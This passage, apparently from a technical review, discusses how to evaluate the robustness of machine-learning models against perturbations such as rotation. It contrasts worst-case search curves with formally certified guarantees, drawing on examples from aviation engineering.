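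Brown and colleagues also advise evaluators to plot performance against the size of the perturbation, such as the angle of rotation, and to prefer models that tolerate larger changes before falling below a required level. They recommend changing the real scene as well as the recorded data where possible. They also recommend testing separately on data from new sensors or new conditions, so they don't treat a perturbation test as a substitute for testing under distribution shift.

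The report thus accepts a searched worst case as evidence but sets no standard for how thorough the search has to be. It describes the resulting curve as "a lower bound or worst-case robustness for the model", which is true only if the search is complete. Suppose the required accuracy is 80% and the searched curve falls below it at 20 degrees. The true curve may already have fallen below it at 12 degrees, and a buyer who relies on the report's wording could approve the model for a camera that tilts by 15 degrees.

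The report also recommends that developers hand over the model itself, so that evaluators can test it without revealing the test data. With that access, an independent evaluator can repeat the search with a stronger method.

Engineers who work on aircraft tend to want formal guarantees as well as a search for failures. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, need deterministic guarantees, so they reject both unsound methods and randomised ones like Kumar and colleagues'. Durand and colleagues, two of whom work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, argue that regulated uses require formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions. By this standard, a search that finds a failure is enough to reject a model, but no search is enough to approve one.

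If a verifier can handle the model, an evaluator can plot both the searched score and the certified share against the angle. Suppose the model is required to score at least 80%, and the certified curve falls below that at 8 degrees and the searched curve at 20. The model then meets the requirement below 8 degrees and misses it from 20 on. Between those angles, the evidence doesn't establish whether the model meets it.
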